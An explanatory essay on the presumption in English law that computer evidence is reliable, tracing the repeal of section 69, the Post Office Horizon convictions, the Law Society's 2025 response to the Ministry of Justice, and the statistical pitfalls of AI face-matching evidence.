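# The Law Society of England and Wales on the presumption that computer evidence is reliable

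## How courts came to presume that computers work, and what happened in the Post Office cases (1984 to 2024)

The Law Society of England and Wales is the professional body for solicitors, the lawyers who advise clients directly and prepare their cases. Its view of computer evidence matters because solicitors handle that evidence while there is still time to question it. A defence solicitor asks the prosecution for error logs, applies for legal aid to pay an expert, and advises the client on whether to plead guilty. Other solicitors work for the prosecutors who receive requests for logs. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence that opened in January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption that computer evidence is reliable should change. The Society replied on the profession's behalf that April.

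Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer producing evidence was operating correctly at the relevant time, unless there is evidence to the contrary. If such evidence displaces this rebuttable presumption, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked. The presumption comes from the common law, which judges make case by case, not from an Act of Parliament. It has covered computers in criminal trials since April 2000, when Parliament's repeal of a stricter test came into force.

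### Section 69

The stricter test was section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*. It made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible, meaning that the court could not consider it at all, unless the party relying on it showed that:

- there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because somebody had used the computer improperly; and
- the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

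The Court of Appeal ruled in *Regina v Minors, Regina v Harper* (1988) that if the defence objected, the judge might have to hold a trial within a trial to decide whether to admit the printout as evidence.

This burden looked heavy on paper, but one witness could discharge it. In R v Shephard, decided by the House of Lords in December 1992 and reported in 1993, a store detective with no technical expertise vouched for a shop's tills. Lord Griffiths thought that a party would "very rarely" need an expert, and that it would normally be enough to call somebody who knew what the computer was supposed to do and could say that it was doing it. James Christie, a software tester and former IT auditor, thinks this ruling made section 69 ineffective as a safeguard. Some people saw this effect at the time, including Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, who wrote to the trade press in January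 1993 that courts would now treat anything a computer had printed as true. The fullest study of the section's repeal is Christie (2023), *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*.

But a determined defence could still make some use of the section. In one five-week trial in 1995, Newbury and Teal, the court spent 15 to 20 hours on whether the prosecution had satisfied it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson credited the section with many, perhaps most, of the victories that defendants had won on computer matters. His example was John Munden, a police officer who was convicted of attempted deception after complaining to his bank about withdrawals he had not made. His conviction was overturned on appeal after the bank refused to supply evidence to support its records.

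### The case for repeal

In 1995 the Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform, consulted on repealing section 69. Its paper *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* offered a choice between keeping the section and repealing it, which would leave the matter to the common law. The Commission seems not to have considered replacing it with another safeguard.

The final report, in 1997, listed five problems with section 69. It did not address the main causes of computer error. Advancing technology made it increasingly impractical to examine and certify a whole system. A party who had merely received a computer document, such as a customer with a bank statement, could not vouch for the machine that made it. The section applied to printouts but not to evidence from experts who had relied on computers, which the Commissioners thought illogical. The last problem was a ruling in DPP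 v McKeown, a case about a breath-testing machine with a faulty clock, but the House of Lords had already resolved it by holding that the clock had no bearing on the alcohol reading.

The consultation paper also described a worrying tactic, in which defence lawyers raised "smoke-screens" by cross-examining on the fallibility of computers in general rather than on the record before the court. The common law offered a way to avoid this, because courts already presumed that mechanical instruments were in order, and the Commissioners expected them to treat computers the same way.

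The objection the Commissioners took most seriously came from David Ormerod, then a lecturer at Nottingham University. He cited Dillon v R, a Privy Council decision that courts will not presume facts central to an offence. Where the computer's figure is the whole case, presuming it correct comes close to presuming guilt. The Commissioners answered that prosecutors had often proved drink-driving from a machine's reading, and that Dillon concerned the acts of officials. That answer may be adequate for a breathalyser, which performs one measurement, but it is much weaker for a large accounting system. Christie counts eight references to drink-driving evidence in the 1997 report but only one use of the word "software".

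The first of the five problems rested on one source. Colin Tapper, an Oxford professor and a pioneer of computer law, wrote in 1991 that most computer errors are either "immediately detectable" or the result of somebody entering wrong data. The Commissioners reasoned from this that section 69 dealt with faults that would be obvious anyway and missed the data-entry errors that caused the harm.

Christie checked the article and found that Tapper was criticising a different statute, the Civil Evidence Act 1968. He called it "quite extraordinarily lax" because it let in computer records even if the person who supplied the information did not know whether it was true. The Commissioners had used this criticism to argue for looser rules on admitting computer evidence. Later in the same article, Tapper quoted American judgments requiring prosecutors to hand over the program before trial so that the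 defence could cross-examine on it. The Commissioners also took from Tapper the point about recipients who cannot vouch for a document, but there too he was writing about civil cases, and he called the position in criminal proceedings "satisfactory".

According to Christie, the other experts fared no better. Stephen Castell, an IT consultant who had reported to the Treasury, recommended repealing section 69 but said that this "should not be in isolation". He also wanted a recognised body to set standards for how organisations design and run their systems. Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer, in a 1982 book, had proposed a sworn statement in seven parts covering the system's components, testing, updates and security. An organisation could keep six parts on file and add the seventh, about the particular printout, when a case arose.

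Christie's reading of the quotations is persuasive, and both Castell and Kelman told him that the Commission had misrepresented them. But the experts as a group did not necessarily want section 69 kept. Castell and Tapper both thought that courts should worry less about whether to admit a computer record and more about how far to trust it. They wanted some way of establishing that trust, but the Commissioners left out this part of their argument. Christie also concludes that the Commissioners had decided on repeal from the start and chose quotations to support it. This is an inference about motive, and the texts would look much the same if the Commissioners had not understood software.

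Christie names five bodies that complained about section 69: BT, the Crown Prosecution Service, the Department of Trade and Industry, the Inland Revenue and the Post Office. The Law Society is not among them, but the list doesn't show whether or how the Society replied in 1995. In May 1998 its magazine, the Gazette, printed an article by Kelman warning that repeal would have very serious consequences. Much later, with the benefit of hindsight, one solicitor, Sam De Silva, a former chair of the Society's Technology and Law Committee, gave the Gazette his opinion that the Commission "did not really understand the nature of software, hardware and IT systems".

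Parliament gave the change little thought. The government accepted the Commission's report in December 1998 because it would simplify the law and let in more evidence (Hansard, 1998). In committee in June 1999, the Home Office minister Paul Boateng fairly pointed out that shops were having to supply certificates for ordinary till receipts, and that a defendant might lose helpful computer evidence for lack of proof that the machine worked. He also joked that only eight-year-olds understood computers. The committee agreed to the clause without dissent, and the repeal took effect on 14 April 2000, according to the official text of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*.

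### How the presumption works at trial

The prosecution must still prove guilt, but the presumption relieves it of having to prove that the computer was working properly. The steps are as follows.

1. The prosecution produces the computer record. It need not call anyone to say that the computer worked. If a person typed in the information, the separate rules on hearsay also apply, as the CPS's *Computer Records Evidence*, guidance for prosecutors, explains.
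2. The court presumes that the computer was functioning properly. If the defence has nothing to put against it, the matter ends there.
3. The defence can point to evidence that the computer may have been at fault. In principle the threshold is low.
4. If the defence crosses it, the burden shifts. The prosecution must now prove that the source is reliable, and the barrister Stephen Mason notes that in a criminal trial it must do so to the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt.

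Everything therefore depends on the third step. In 1997 the Commissioners asked how a defendant could produce such evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". They answered that courts would demand only what a person in that position could be expected to give, so it might take "very little" to rebut the presumption. They thought no defendant who had no means of finding a malfunction would be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence of one.

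This has not held up. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022) explains why defendants can seldom begin to challenge computer evidence. Software faults can look like normal behaviour, so the user may not know that anything has failed, let alone which record would show it. The other side holds the records, so the defence must ask for them. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) notes that courts tend to reject general requests as "fishing expeditions". A specific request would have to identify the fault, which the defendant needs the records to discover.

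Faults are also common. Marshall and colleagues put a good error rate for new code at 10 per thousand lines, and say that programmers rarely achieve one. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, ran to tens of millions of lines. Even at one error per thousand, ten million lines would contain 10,000 errors. Most would never matter, but it makes little sense to ask whether such a system was "working". Section 69 relied on the same yes-or-no question. Peter Ladkin and three fellow computer scientists argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption that replaced it reflects how software behaves.

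### A £5,000 shortfall under each rule

Suppose a branch's computer system records £45,000 in the safe, but a count finds £40,000. The prosecution says the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who runs the branch, took the £5,000 difference.

Under section 69, the prosecution must show that the computer was working properly before the jury can hear the £45,000 figure. It calls a manager who knows the system to testify that it was working. After Shephard, that may well be enough. But the defence can ask the manager how he knows, whether other branches had reported trouble that month, whether the supplier had changed the software, and what he would expect to see if the system had entered a cash delivery twice. If his answers are poor enough, the judge excludes the figure, and the prosecution can't show that the £40,000 in the safe is less than it should be.

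The Post Office had faced a version of this problem before Horizon existed. In a letter supporting repeal, the Post Office (1995) explained that the subpostmaster was often the only person who used the branch computer, and so the only one who could give the section 69 evidence. To convict a subpostmaster, it might therefore need the accused to testify that the computer had been working properly.

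Under the presumption, the prosecution submits the printout and calls no witness to show that the computer was working properly. The subpostmaster says that she took nothing and that the figure must be wrong. In the Post Office cases this was not enough, though on the Commissioners' theory it might have been, since she can offer no more. It would help her to have an entry from the supplier's log showing that a fault had counted a £5,000 delivery twice that week. The burden would then shift to the prosecution, which would have to prove that the fault did not affect her branch. But she has never seen the log and may not know that it exists.

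The two rules differ most when nobody in court knows whether the fault occurred. In that situation, the figure was inadmissible under section 69, properly applied, but is admissible under the presumption.

### Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches from 1999. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office often brought a private prosecution against the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

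Some of the shortfalls were not real. Christie (2020), in *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal and the presumption of the dependability...*, describes a fault first noticed at the Dalmellington branch in Ayrshire. The screen froze while a user was acknowledging a delivery of £8,000 in cash, so she pressed the key again. Each press made her responsible for another £8,000, leaving a discrepancy of £24,000. Another fault made accounts appear balanced to branches while the central system recorded a debt against them. Neither fault fits Tapper's remark about errors being obvious or the user's own.

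The third step of the presumption failed in Tracy Felstead's prosecution. Her lawyers instructed an expert, Michael Turner, who had written the 1993 letters. He drew up a detailed request for Horizon records. The Post Office asked who would pay, and somebody suggested it would cost £20,000. Turner never gave evidence. In 2002 the court convicted Felstead, then 19, and sent her to Holloway prison.

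Some sources put the number of convictions at over 700, and others at more than 900. The lower figure covers only the cases that the Post Office itself prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. The higher figure also includes cases brought by other authorities, including the Crown Prosecution Service and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The presumption is a rule of English and Welsh law, so the higher figure overstates how many convictions it could have affected.

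The courts learned what was wrong with Horizon through a civil action, Bates v Post Office, which 557 claimants brought at a cost of tens of millions of pounds. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and that Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to them. He also rejected an argument that bears on the presumption itself. The Post Office's expert had put the chance that the system was behind any particular error at about two in a million. Christie calculates that at that rate, a system handling eight million transactions a day goes wrong sixteen times a day. The expert's figure applies to a transaction picked at random, but a prosecutor looks at a branch because its accounts do not balance. Knowing that a system is right nearly all the time does not establish how many of the shortfalls in such branches come from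 theft and how many from faults.

The Post Office had by then agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the action. Appeals followed, and by June 2022 the courts had quashed more than 70 convictions. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024. It covered convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences linked to branches using Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act. Nobody had to prove that Horizon had malfunctioned in their own case, and the presumption that computers work was left unchanged.

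### How much the presumption explains

Bohm and colleagues call the presumption "the cause of widespread injustice", and the timing is consistent with that, since repeal took effect just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. But the Post Office's conduct caused much injustice that no rule about computers would have prevented.

Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, a running record of Horizon's faults. Its entries could have supplied the evidence to the contrary needed to rebut the presumption, and prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. Yet the Post Office first disclosed these records in 2018, in the civil case, and only after resisting. Marshall and colleagues, drawing on the judgment, describe how its solicitors questioned whether the log existed, its counsel then called the log "a complete red herring", and the Post Office then said that it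 had no power to hand it over. The Court of Appeal cleared Felstead and 38 others in 2021 on the grounds that a fair trial had not been possible, given how much depended on Horizon's data, and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. The second ground concerns the prosecutor's conduct, not the presumption.

Keeping section 69 might not have saved many of the sub-postmasters. After Shephard, the Post Office could have called a manager to say that Horizon worked, and juries did sometimes hear arguments about whether it was reliable. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, which ended in her conviction, the prosecuting barrister conceded that every computer has glitches. He told the jury that Horizon handled 14 million transactions a day and that the Post Office would fall apart if it did not work.

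Still, the presumption allowed the Post Office to prosecute without checking the computer's figures, which bad conduct alone would not have allowed. Fujitsu held audit data recording every keystroke in a branch, which was the best evidence of what had happened. Fraser found that the Post Office had often not obtained this data, apparently in part because Fujitsu charged for access. A prosecutor who had to prove that the figure was right would have had reason to pay. The presumption must also have affected pleas, since a defendant who cannot challenge the central figure has little to gain from a trial, though nobody can say how many pleaded guilty for that reason. On this evidence, non-disclosure was the more direct cause of the wrongful convictions, and the presumption allowed it to go unnoticed for so long.

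### The 2020 proposal

In August 2020 Alex Chalk, then a junior justice minister, invited Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for Felstead, to suggest improvements. Marshall assembled a group of lawyers and computer specialists, including Christie. They submitted their paper that November, and the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies announced its publication in December.

Their scheme has two stages, disclosure and then proof. When somebody challenges computer evidence on reasonable, as opposed to fanciful, grounds, the party relying on it must hand over its records of known bugs and what it did about them, its security standards, relevant audits, and evidence that it manages error reports and system changes properly. A person with suitable authority and knowledge must confirm that the party has searched properly. The challenger does not have to say which fault the records might reveal,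 so the scheme avoids the circularity that defeats requests under the present rule. For off-the-shelf software, the version number and the supplier's published release notes would generally be enough.

A party has to provide proof only if those records give cause for concern, because they show a high level of defects or a specific fault that might bear on the evidence, or because the party cannot show adequate control of its own system. It must then prove that none of these problems might affect the evidence. Marshall and colleagues expect the first stage to cost little, because any well-run system generates the documents anyway, and lacking them suggests that the system is not well run.

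The scheme's main weakness, which Horizon exposed, is that it relies on the party holding the records to search for them honestly. The Post Office misled a High Court judge about its error log. A signed confirmation would at least give the court a named person to hold responsible. It is also unclear what would count as reasonable grounds when a subpostmaster knows only that the money was never there. Marshall and colleagues thought such safeguards would probably have averted the disaster, but conceded that some injustice might still have occurred.

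Chalk's department reportedly passed the paper to the Attorney General and to the chair of the committee that writes the rules of criminal procedure. The Law Gazette could find no sign that either had acted on it. On 17 May 2022 another justice minister, James Cartlidge, told the Commons that the government had "no plans to review the presumption", because it applied widely and could be rebutted. Bohm and colleagues proposed the two-stage scheme again in June, but the Ministry of Justice did not seek views on changing the presumption until January 2025.

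## The Law Society's answer to the Ministry of Justice, 2025

The Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* on 21 January 2025 and gave people twelve weeks to reply, until 15 April. In the foreword, the justice minister Sarah Sackman wrote that Horizon had exposed the limitations of the presumption. The Ministry did not propose a replacement. It asked five questions, all limited to criminal cases:

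1. Is the presumption fit for purpose, how easy is it to rebut, and what gets in the way?
2. Where else must somebody certify that software is reliable, and what are the lessons?
3. If the rule changed, what would be the most practicable solution, what safeguards would it need, and are there enough qualified experts?
4. How should the law define computer evidence?
5. What other factors matter?

### Generated or merely recorded

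Only on the definition did the Ministry offer a provisional answer of its own. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates and to leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records. Otherwise, it feared, a revived section 69 could apply to everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. It gave these examples of evidence that a reform should cover:

- accounting programs such as Horizon
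- automated fraud or plagiarism detection
- automated reports based on records that people enter into devices, such as the handheld ones that hospital staff use to log patient interactions

It would exclude:

- text messages, emails and social media posts
- digital photographs and video
- breathalyser readouts
- reports of data extracted from mobile phones

Some of these are easy to classify. Horizon calculated a balance that no person had typed in, whereas a text message contains what somebody wrote. But a breathalyser also calculates its reading, so it is hard to see how it merely "captures" the figure.

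The exclusion makes more sense as a way to limit extra work. The Ministry was worried about offences that courts handle in large numbers, such as driving offences. Its press release of the same day, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, included a warning that making the prosecution prove that a device works "could impact how quickly cases can be completed". Leaving out breathalysers would keep drink-driving prosecutions much as they are. The Ministry didn't mention speed cameras, so it is unclear whether they would be excluded too.

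In the same release the Ministry blamed the Post Office convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It accepted that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, but thought a change could help defendants question computer evidence.

The Law Society's first comment put more weight on the presumption itself. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said in a statement that the presumption had "contributed to the miscarriages of justice in the Post Office scandal", according to an article on the review by BCS (2025), the professional body for IT. He asked the government only to consider whether to reform it.

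### What the Society proposed in April

The Society sent its full response in April. This section relies on the summary on the Society's policy web page, *AI and lawtech*, and on public statements by Richard Atkinson, then its president, not on the full text. Apart from a passage on AI, the Society made four main points.

One of the Law Society's arguments was that the law should not treat computers as infallible. On the day the call closed, Computer Weekly's *Computer and law experts respond to call for opinions on computer evidence* quoted Atkinson as saying that because technology is increasingly complex, "we should not assume computers are flawless". Few people would disagree, but accepting this would not in itself require a prosecutor to do anything. Courts have only ever presumed that the computer in question was working properly at the time, not that computers are flawless. Seema Misra's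 prosecutor told the jury that every computer has glitches, and still won a conviction. In the case of the £5,000 shortfall, where the system records £45,000 and the safe holds £40,000, the prosecution could also admit that computers have glitches and still rely on the £45,000 figure.

The Society's most substantial proposal was that, "across the board", the technical standards and performance of computer systems should be subject to assurance, regular review and disclosure. Assurance presumably means that somebody competent has checked the system against a standard. Regular review means repeating the check as the software changes, and disclosure means giving the results to the other side. A prosecutor would therefore need a file on the system as well as a printout from it. If a bank or phone company runs the system, the prosecutor would have to get the file from that company.

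In its summary, the Society does not specify who would do the checking or what would happen if a prosecutor could not produce the file. If the court had to exclude the evidence, the rule could be stricter than section 69 was after the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, but if the judge could only tell the jury that the file was missing, the rule might change very little.

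Assurance does not show that software has no faults. In its submission to the Ministry, BCS (2025) described how British regulators certify safety-critical software in aviation and nuclear power. Certification shows only that the developers worked to a standard and that the software met set criteria under specific conditions. A system could pass every check and still count a cash delivery twice when a screen froze. The prosecution could then show the jury the certificate, which would hurt the subpostmaster's defence.

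Disclosure would help her more, but how much depends on what "performance" covers. If it means an overall error rate, she might receive something like the two-in-a-million figure that the Post Office's expert produced in the civil case, from which she could learn nothing about her own branch. BCS was more specific, asking for much the same records as Marshall and colleagues had requested in 2020 and specifying that they should include error logs, change logs and security patches.

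The error log might contain the entry the subpostmaster needs to displace the presumption. If "across the board" means that prosecutors must disclose this material in every case, she would not have to ask for it. Under the 2020 scheme, she would first have to challenge the evidence on reasonable grounds.

### Who should define computer evidence

The Society also wanted experts to define the terms on which the Ministry's distinction depends, since courts would otherwise face legal uncertainty. Its own paraphrase illustrates the problem. The Ministry had referred to evidence generated by software, but the Society described the definition as covering evidence generated by "software or a device". The New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025) reported a statement in which Atkinson used the same phrase. The Society's version includes breathalysers, which are devices that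 generate a number, although the Ministry had expressly excluded them.

The definition determines which exhibits need the extra work from prosecutors. The £45,000 balance would need it under any plausible definition, but the Ministry's definition would exempt video of the subpostmaster at the safe.

But the experts who replied to the Ministry disagreed. BCS accepted the Ministry's distinction, reasoning that a photograph or a scanned document does not usually depend on complex software. Yet its proposed definition covered any data that a computer creates, stores, transmits or manipulates, which would include the photograph. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives and paralegals, wanted to put a definition in the Criminal Procedure Rules. In a letter to the Ministry, also headed *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, it suggested adapting a rule from Maryland's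 civil courts, so that evidence would not count as computer-generated merely because somebody had typed, copied or stored it on a computer.

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, thought it neither possible nor desirable to separate the Ministry's excluded items from the software around them. Phone extraction reports, for instance, depend on forensic tools that have bugs. He also cited the example of James Christie, who paid by debit card at the Harbour Café in Girvan, Ayrshire, but found the payment listed on his bank statement as made at the Harbourside Café in Lynmouth, Devon, 450 miles away. The till, the bank and the card network might each have been working properly, and the error might have arisen only in the way they exchanged data.

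The example is strong because a card payment looks like something a computer merely records, and a false location could give a guilty person an alibi or deprive an innocent person of one. Still, if Mason is right that the distinction fails, any new rule would apply to a very large number of exhibits. A definition from experts wouldn't settle how much of that work the courts have the resources to do, which is partly a political decision.

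### Civil cases

Atkinson also asked the government to consider similar safeguards in civil cases. These matter when an organisation can choose between prosecuting somebody and suing them. The Post Office could sue the subpostmaster for the £5,000 and rely on the same printout. Suing would already be easier, since a claimant has to prove a case only on the balance of probabilities, and it would become more attractive if Parliament tightened only the criminal rule.

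The presumption comes up in civil courts. Mason traces his research on it to Job v Halifax, a customer's claim against a bank, in which he represented the customer and the presumption arose in closing speeches. The Ministry's review would not have affected a claim like that.

### Should the presumption stay?

None of the Society's four points directly answers the Ministry's first question. In its summary and Atkinson's statements, the Society does not call on Parliament to abolish the presumption, reverse it or keep it with safeguards. Its proposals are compatible with all three options. The full response may take a clearer position.

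The choice matters most when the prosecution has disclosed everything and the records show no relevant fault, perhaps because nobody noticed one. The Society's safeguards would give the subpostmaster the same file whatever Parliament chose, but her position at trial would depend on that choice. If the presumption stays, the court presumes that the system was working when it produced the £45,000 figure. If Parliament abolishes it, the court starts with no view, and the prosecution must persuade the jury that the figure is right, as with any other disputed fact. If Parliament reverses it, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working before it can rely on the figure at all.

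BCS did answer the question, calling the presumption "increasingly unfit for purpose" and rebutting it "exceptionally difficult", because defendants lack the logs and the money for experts, and few lawyers or judges can assess complex software. Yet it opposed making the prosecution prove that a computer worked before the court could accept its evidence, and did not want section 69 back. It preferred the two-stage scheme of Marshall and colleagues, in which the party relying on the computer has to prove reliability only if its records reveal a problem.

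The submission is not entirely consistent. BCS rejected proof in advance, but it also recommended something that looks much like it: "a trial of the computer evidence" before the trial of the case itself, with independent technical validation. Sam De Silva, who wrote the submission, had said in January that most of the Post Office cases would probably have ended differently if the Post Office had had to prove that Horizon was reliable. The most charitable reading is that BCS wants the burden to move once there is a sign of trouble, and wants disclosure to make those signs easier to find. This would have helped with Horizon, whose supplier kept a long list of known errors, but it would help less with a fault that nobody had logged.

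CILEX sounded more cautious in its press release, *Changes to law on digital evidence in criminal cases* (2025), where it said that reform "must not go too far". But it told the Ministry that it could contemplate removing the presumption if the government first provided money and support for the extra work, and it favoured a new provision similar to section 69, with exceptions. CILEX was therefore readier than BCS to bring back something like the old rule, though BCS had criticised the present one more harshly.

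Mason, the clearest of the three, would put the burden of authenticating electronic evidence on whoever introduces it. To keep this manageable, the parties would first identify the evidence nobody disputes, such as emails between them, and the court would order technical disclosure and expert evaluation only for the rest. He also wanted a code of practice or rule of court for judges and lawyers, which he told Computer Weekly should be "updated regularly by people that know what they are talking about".

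Mason lists "knowing what questions to ask" among the barriers to rebutting the presumption, and says that judges often refuse further disclosure on procedural grounds or because of its claimed cost. The judge in the £5,000 case could see from a code, but not from the Society's general principles, that a request for the month's error log is normal. The weak point is the first step, since a subpostmaster whose solicitor has never seen an error log might agree that the figure is undisputed. Mason proposes training lawyers and judges, which is slow, but the profession will need it under any of these schemes.

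### Cost and delay

The main practical objection is that the courts are too busy for more disputes about computers. CILEX thought that proving every computer reliable at every trial could be "an unnecessary burden on parties, and especially on prosecutors", and both sides might have to pay for experts. It pointed to a backlog of 74,651 cases, which is the Crown Court figure. Magistrates deal with most driving offences, so the backlog and the Ministry's worry about high-volume prosecutions largely concern different courts. Neither CILEX nor the Ministry estimated how much time a new rule would take up. The Society does not discuss cost in its summary.

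Much of the cost, however, would arise once for each system rather than for each case. The Post Office obtained hundreds of convictions using one accounting system, and a single up-to-date file on its faults could have served in all of them. The same should be true of a speed camera that police forces use across the country. CILEX itself expected that courts would quickly settle what evidence they needed and that the burden would then ease. Whether a known fault affected a particular branch on a particular day, the question the Post Office's prosecutors most needed to ask, would still have to be investigated separately each time. Under the schemes of BCS and Mason, however, this would arise only in a minority of cases.

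The fullest case against new burdens is Joe Nahal-Macdonald's *Hard Cases Make Bad Laws*, which the law firm EMM Legal published in February 2025. He argues that the Post Office scandal happened because people broke existing disclosure rules, and that people who ignore one rule will ignore another. This objection is especially serious for the Society's position because disclosure is the part of its proposal that would help a defendant most.

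The best reply is that a failure to disclose is easier to hide than a failure to prove. If a prosecutor withholds an error log, the defence may never learn that it exists, and the trial goes ahead. But everyone in court can see the gap when a prosecutor who has to prove that the system was sound calls no evidence. The reply is only partly successful, because a dishonest organisation could still send a witness to give false assurances. Still, it suggests that disclosure would work better if the court could refuse to rely on the computer's figure when the file is missing or incomplete.

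Nahal-Macdonald's second argument is about EncroChat, an encrypted phone system. French and Dutch authorities obtained its users' messages and passed them to Britain's National Crime Agency from April 2020, and prosecutors used them to convict hundreds of people. He writes that under section 69 the prosecution would have had to show that a secret system run by somebody else was "operating properly", and might have dropped the cases. This is a good reason not to restore section 69 unchanged, but a weaker objection to the Ministry's narrower plan, which would exclude messages between people. It is a bigger problem for Mason, who would have the prosecution validate the software that extracts such messages, and for the Society if "across the board" includes systems that a prosecutor doesn't control. The lighter disclosure that Marshall and colleagues proposed for off-the-shelf software would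 not solve this, because a criminal network's phone system is unlikely to have published release notes.

Nahal-Macdonald accepts that a blanket assumption that computers work may be out of date, but he thinks twelve weeks was too short for such a complicated subject and would have the Law Commission review it, "as it did in 1997". That precedent is awkward because of how the Commission handled its experts the first time. In a new review, it would at least have Horizon as evidence, and it could ask software engineers how computers fail before deciding what courts should presume about them.

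## Evidence produced by algorithms and AI

The Law Society began studying algorithms in criminal justice more than six years before the Ministry of Justice asked about computer evidence. In June 2018 it set up a Technology and Law Policy Commission, whose members included Christina Blacklaws, the Society's president, and Professors Sylvie Delacroix and Sofia Olhede.

### The 2019 commission

The commissioners held four public evidence sessions, interviewed more than 75 experts and read over 82 submissions. *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), which reports their findings, mostly covers tools that help police and prisons make decisions, not evidence for a jury. One of these tools was HART, which Durham Constabulary used to predict whether people in custody would reoffend, so that it could offer those at moderate risk a programme instead of prosecution. HART consists of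 many decision trees. Each sorts the person by a slightly different set of questions, and the prediction is the risk level reached by the most trees. Durham trained it on 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012.

The commissioners found few explicit standards for such tools and little openness about them. Legal Futures' *Panel urges regulation of algorithms used in criminal justice system* quotes a statement in which Blacklaws said police, prisons and border forces were "innovating in silos". The commissioners recommended a national register of algorithmic systems in criminal justice, listing each system's audits and its training and test data. They also wanted public bodies to declare the lawful basis of every system in advance, because they doubted that police had a clear basis for facial recognition or for some searches of mobile phones.

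Progress on both has been partial. The nearest thing to a register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a 2021 scheme for publishing descriptions of public bodies' algorithmic tools. The government made it compulsory for central departments but not for police forces. On lawful basis, the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling dealt with that force's practice and did not create a general rule. According to the AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom* entry, there was still no statute specifically on AI in criminal proceedings in September 2025, though general laws on police evidence, equality and data protection might limit its use.

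The commissioners received few submissions on digital forensics, the part of their subject closest to the presumption. Veale repeats an account that the judge Sir Brian Leveson gave to a House of Lords committee. A company had recovered messages from a wiped phone, and the defence wanted to know how. The company's scientist refused to explain, both because the method was commercially confidential and because criminals would learn to defeat it. Veale saw this as a threat to "equality of arms", the principle that an accused person needs the same access to relevant knowledge as the prosecutor.

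### What the Society said about AI in 2025

In its response to the Ministry, the Law Society said that courts need to consider the outputs of AI, including generative AI, carefully when parties use them as evidence. This is sensible, but a judge could not tell from it what to ask for. The Society also said that any change to the law should follow existing regulation, best industry practice and the transparency requirements for automated decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 report by the Society's own commission, which found a lack of best practice and serious gaps in the regulation.

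The Society does not name the transparency requirements in its summary. The most likely candidates are the recording standard and data protection law. A record under the standard describes a tool in general terms, which might help a defence solicitor who didn't know the tool existed, but it would not show how the tool performed in the client's case.

The general data protection regime gives people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic of some automated decisions, but Veale explains that Parliament left this right out of the separate rules for police and prosecutors. Under those rules, as they stood in 2019, police had to tell a person about a significant decision that a computer had made alone, and reconsider it on request, but they did not have to explain how the computer had reached it. Even the general regime, which covers banks, restricts people's rights where an organisation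 is using the data to detect crime.

The larger difficulty is that these provisions covered only decisions a computer made "alone". If a detective looks at a face match before making an arrest, the computer has arguably not made the decision alone. Parliament rewrote the provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the test is now whether a human was meaningfully involved. The commissioners had wanted a clearer test of this kind, but it still applies to decisions about a person, not to the reliability of an exhibit.

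These requirements would give a defendant very little to use in court. The police rules require logs of when somebody consulted, altered or combined personal data, and a defence solicitor could name these in a disclosure request. But the logs exist for the Information Commissioner, not for the person concerned, and they would show who ran a search but not whether its result was right. The commissioners thought individual rights to an explanation "unlikely to be very helpful" in criminal justice, given the imbalance of power and the decline of legal aid.

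### A system that works properly and is still wrong

The presumption concerns whether a computer was operating correctly. That question was at least relevant to Horizon, because a program that counts one delivery of cash twice has a fault. But many AI systems estimate what is probable from patterns in data, and some of their estimates will be wrong even when the software works as its designers intended.

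Suppose police use face-matching software to compare a CCTV image of a burglar with a million stored faces, one of which is the burglar's. The software finds the burglar, but it also reports a false match in one of every 10,000 comparisons between different people.

- The 999,999 other faces produce about 100 false matches.
- The burglar's face produces one true match.
- The search therefore returns about 101 matches, and any one of them has roughly a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

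A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that the software makes a false match only once in 10,000 comparisons. The jury might take this to mean that the defendant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, when the chance is about 99% if the match is the only evidence. The Post Office's expert invited a similar mistake with his figure of two in a million.

If other evidence had already narrowed the suspects to ten people, including the burglar, and police ran the software only on those ten, the nine innocent people would produce an average of 0.0009 false matches. A match would then be right more than 99.9% of the time. The software and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the number of people the police searched and what else they knew are different.

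Real searches are more complicated than the million-face search. Police may see a ranked list of candidates, the error rate depends on image quality, and an innocent person who resembles the burglar is more likely than average to match. These complications do not make the presumption more useful. In the million-face search, the court would correctly presume that the software was working properly. A defendant who looked for evidence of a malfunction would find none, because false matches are part of the software's normal output. Restoring section 69 would not help either, since the prosecution could prove that the system had been operating properly at all material times.

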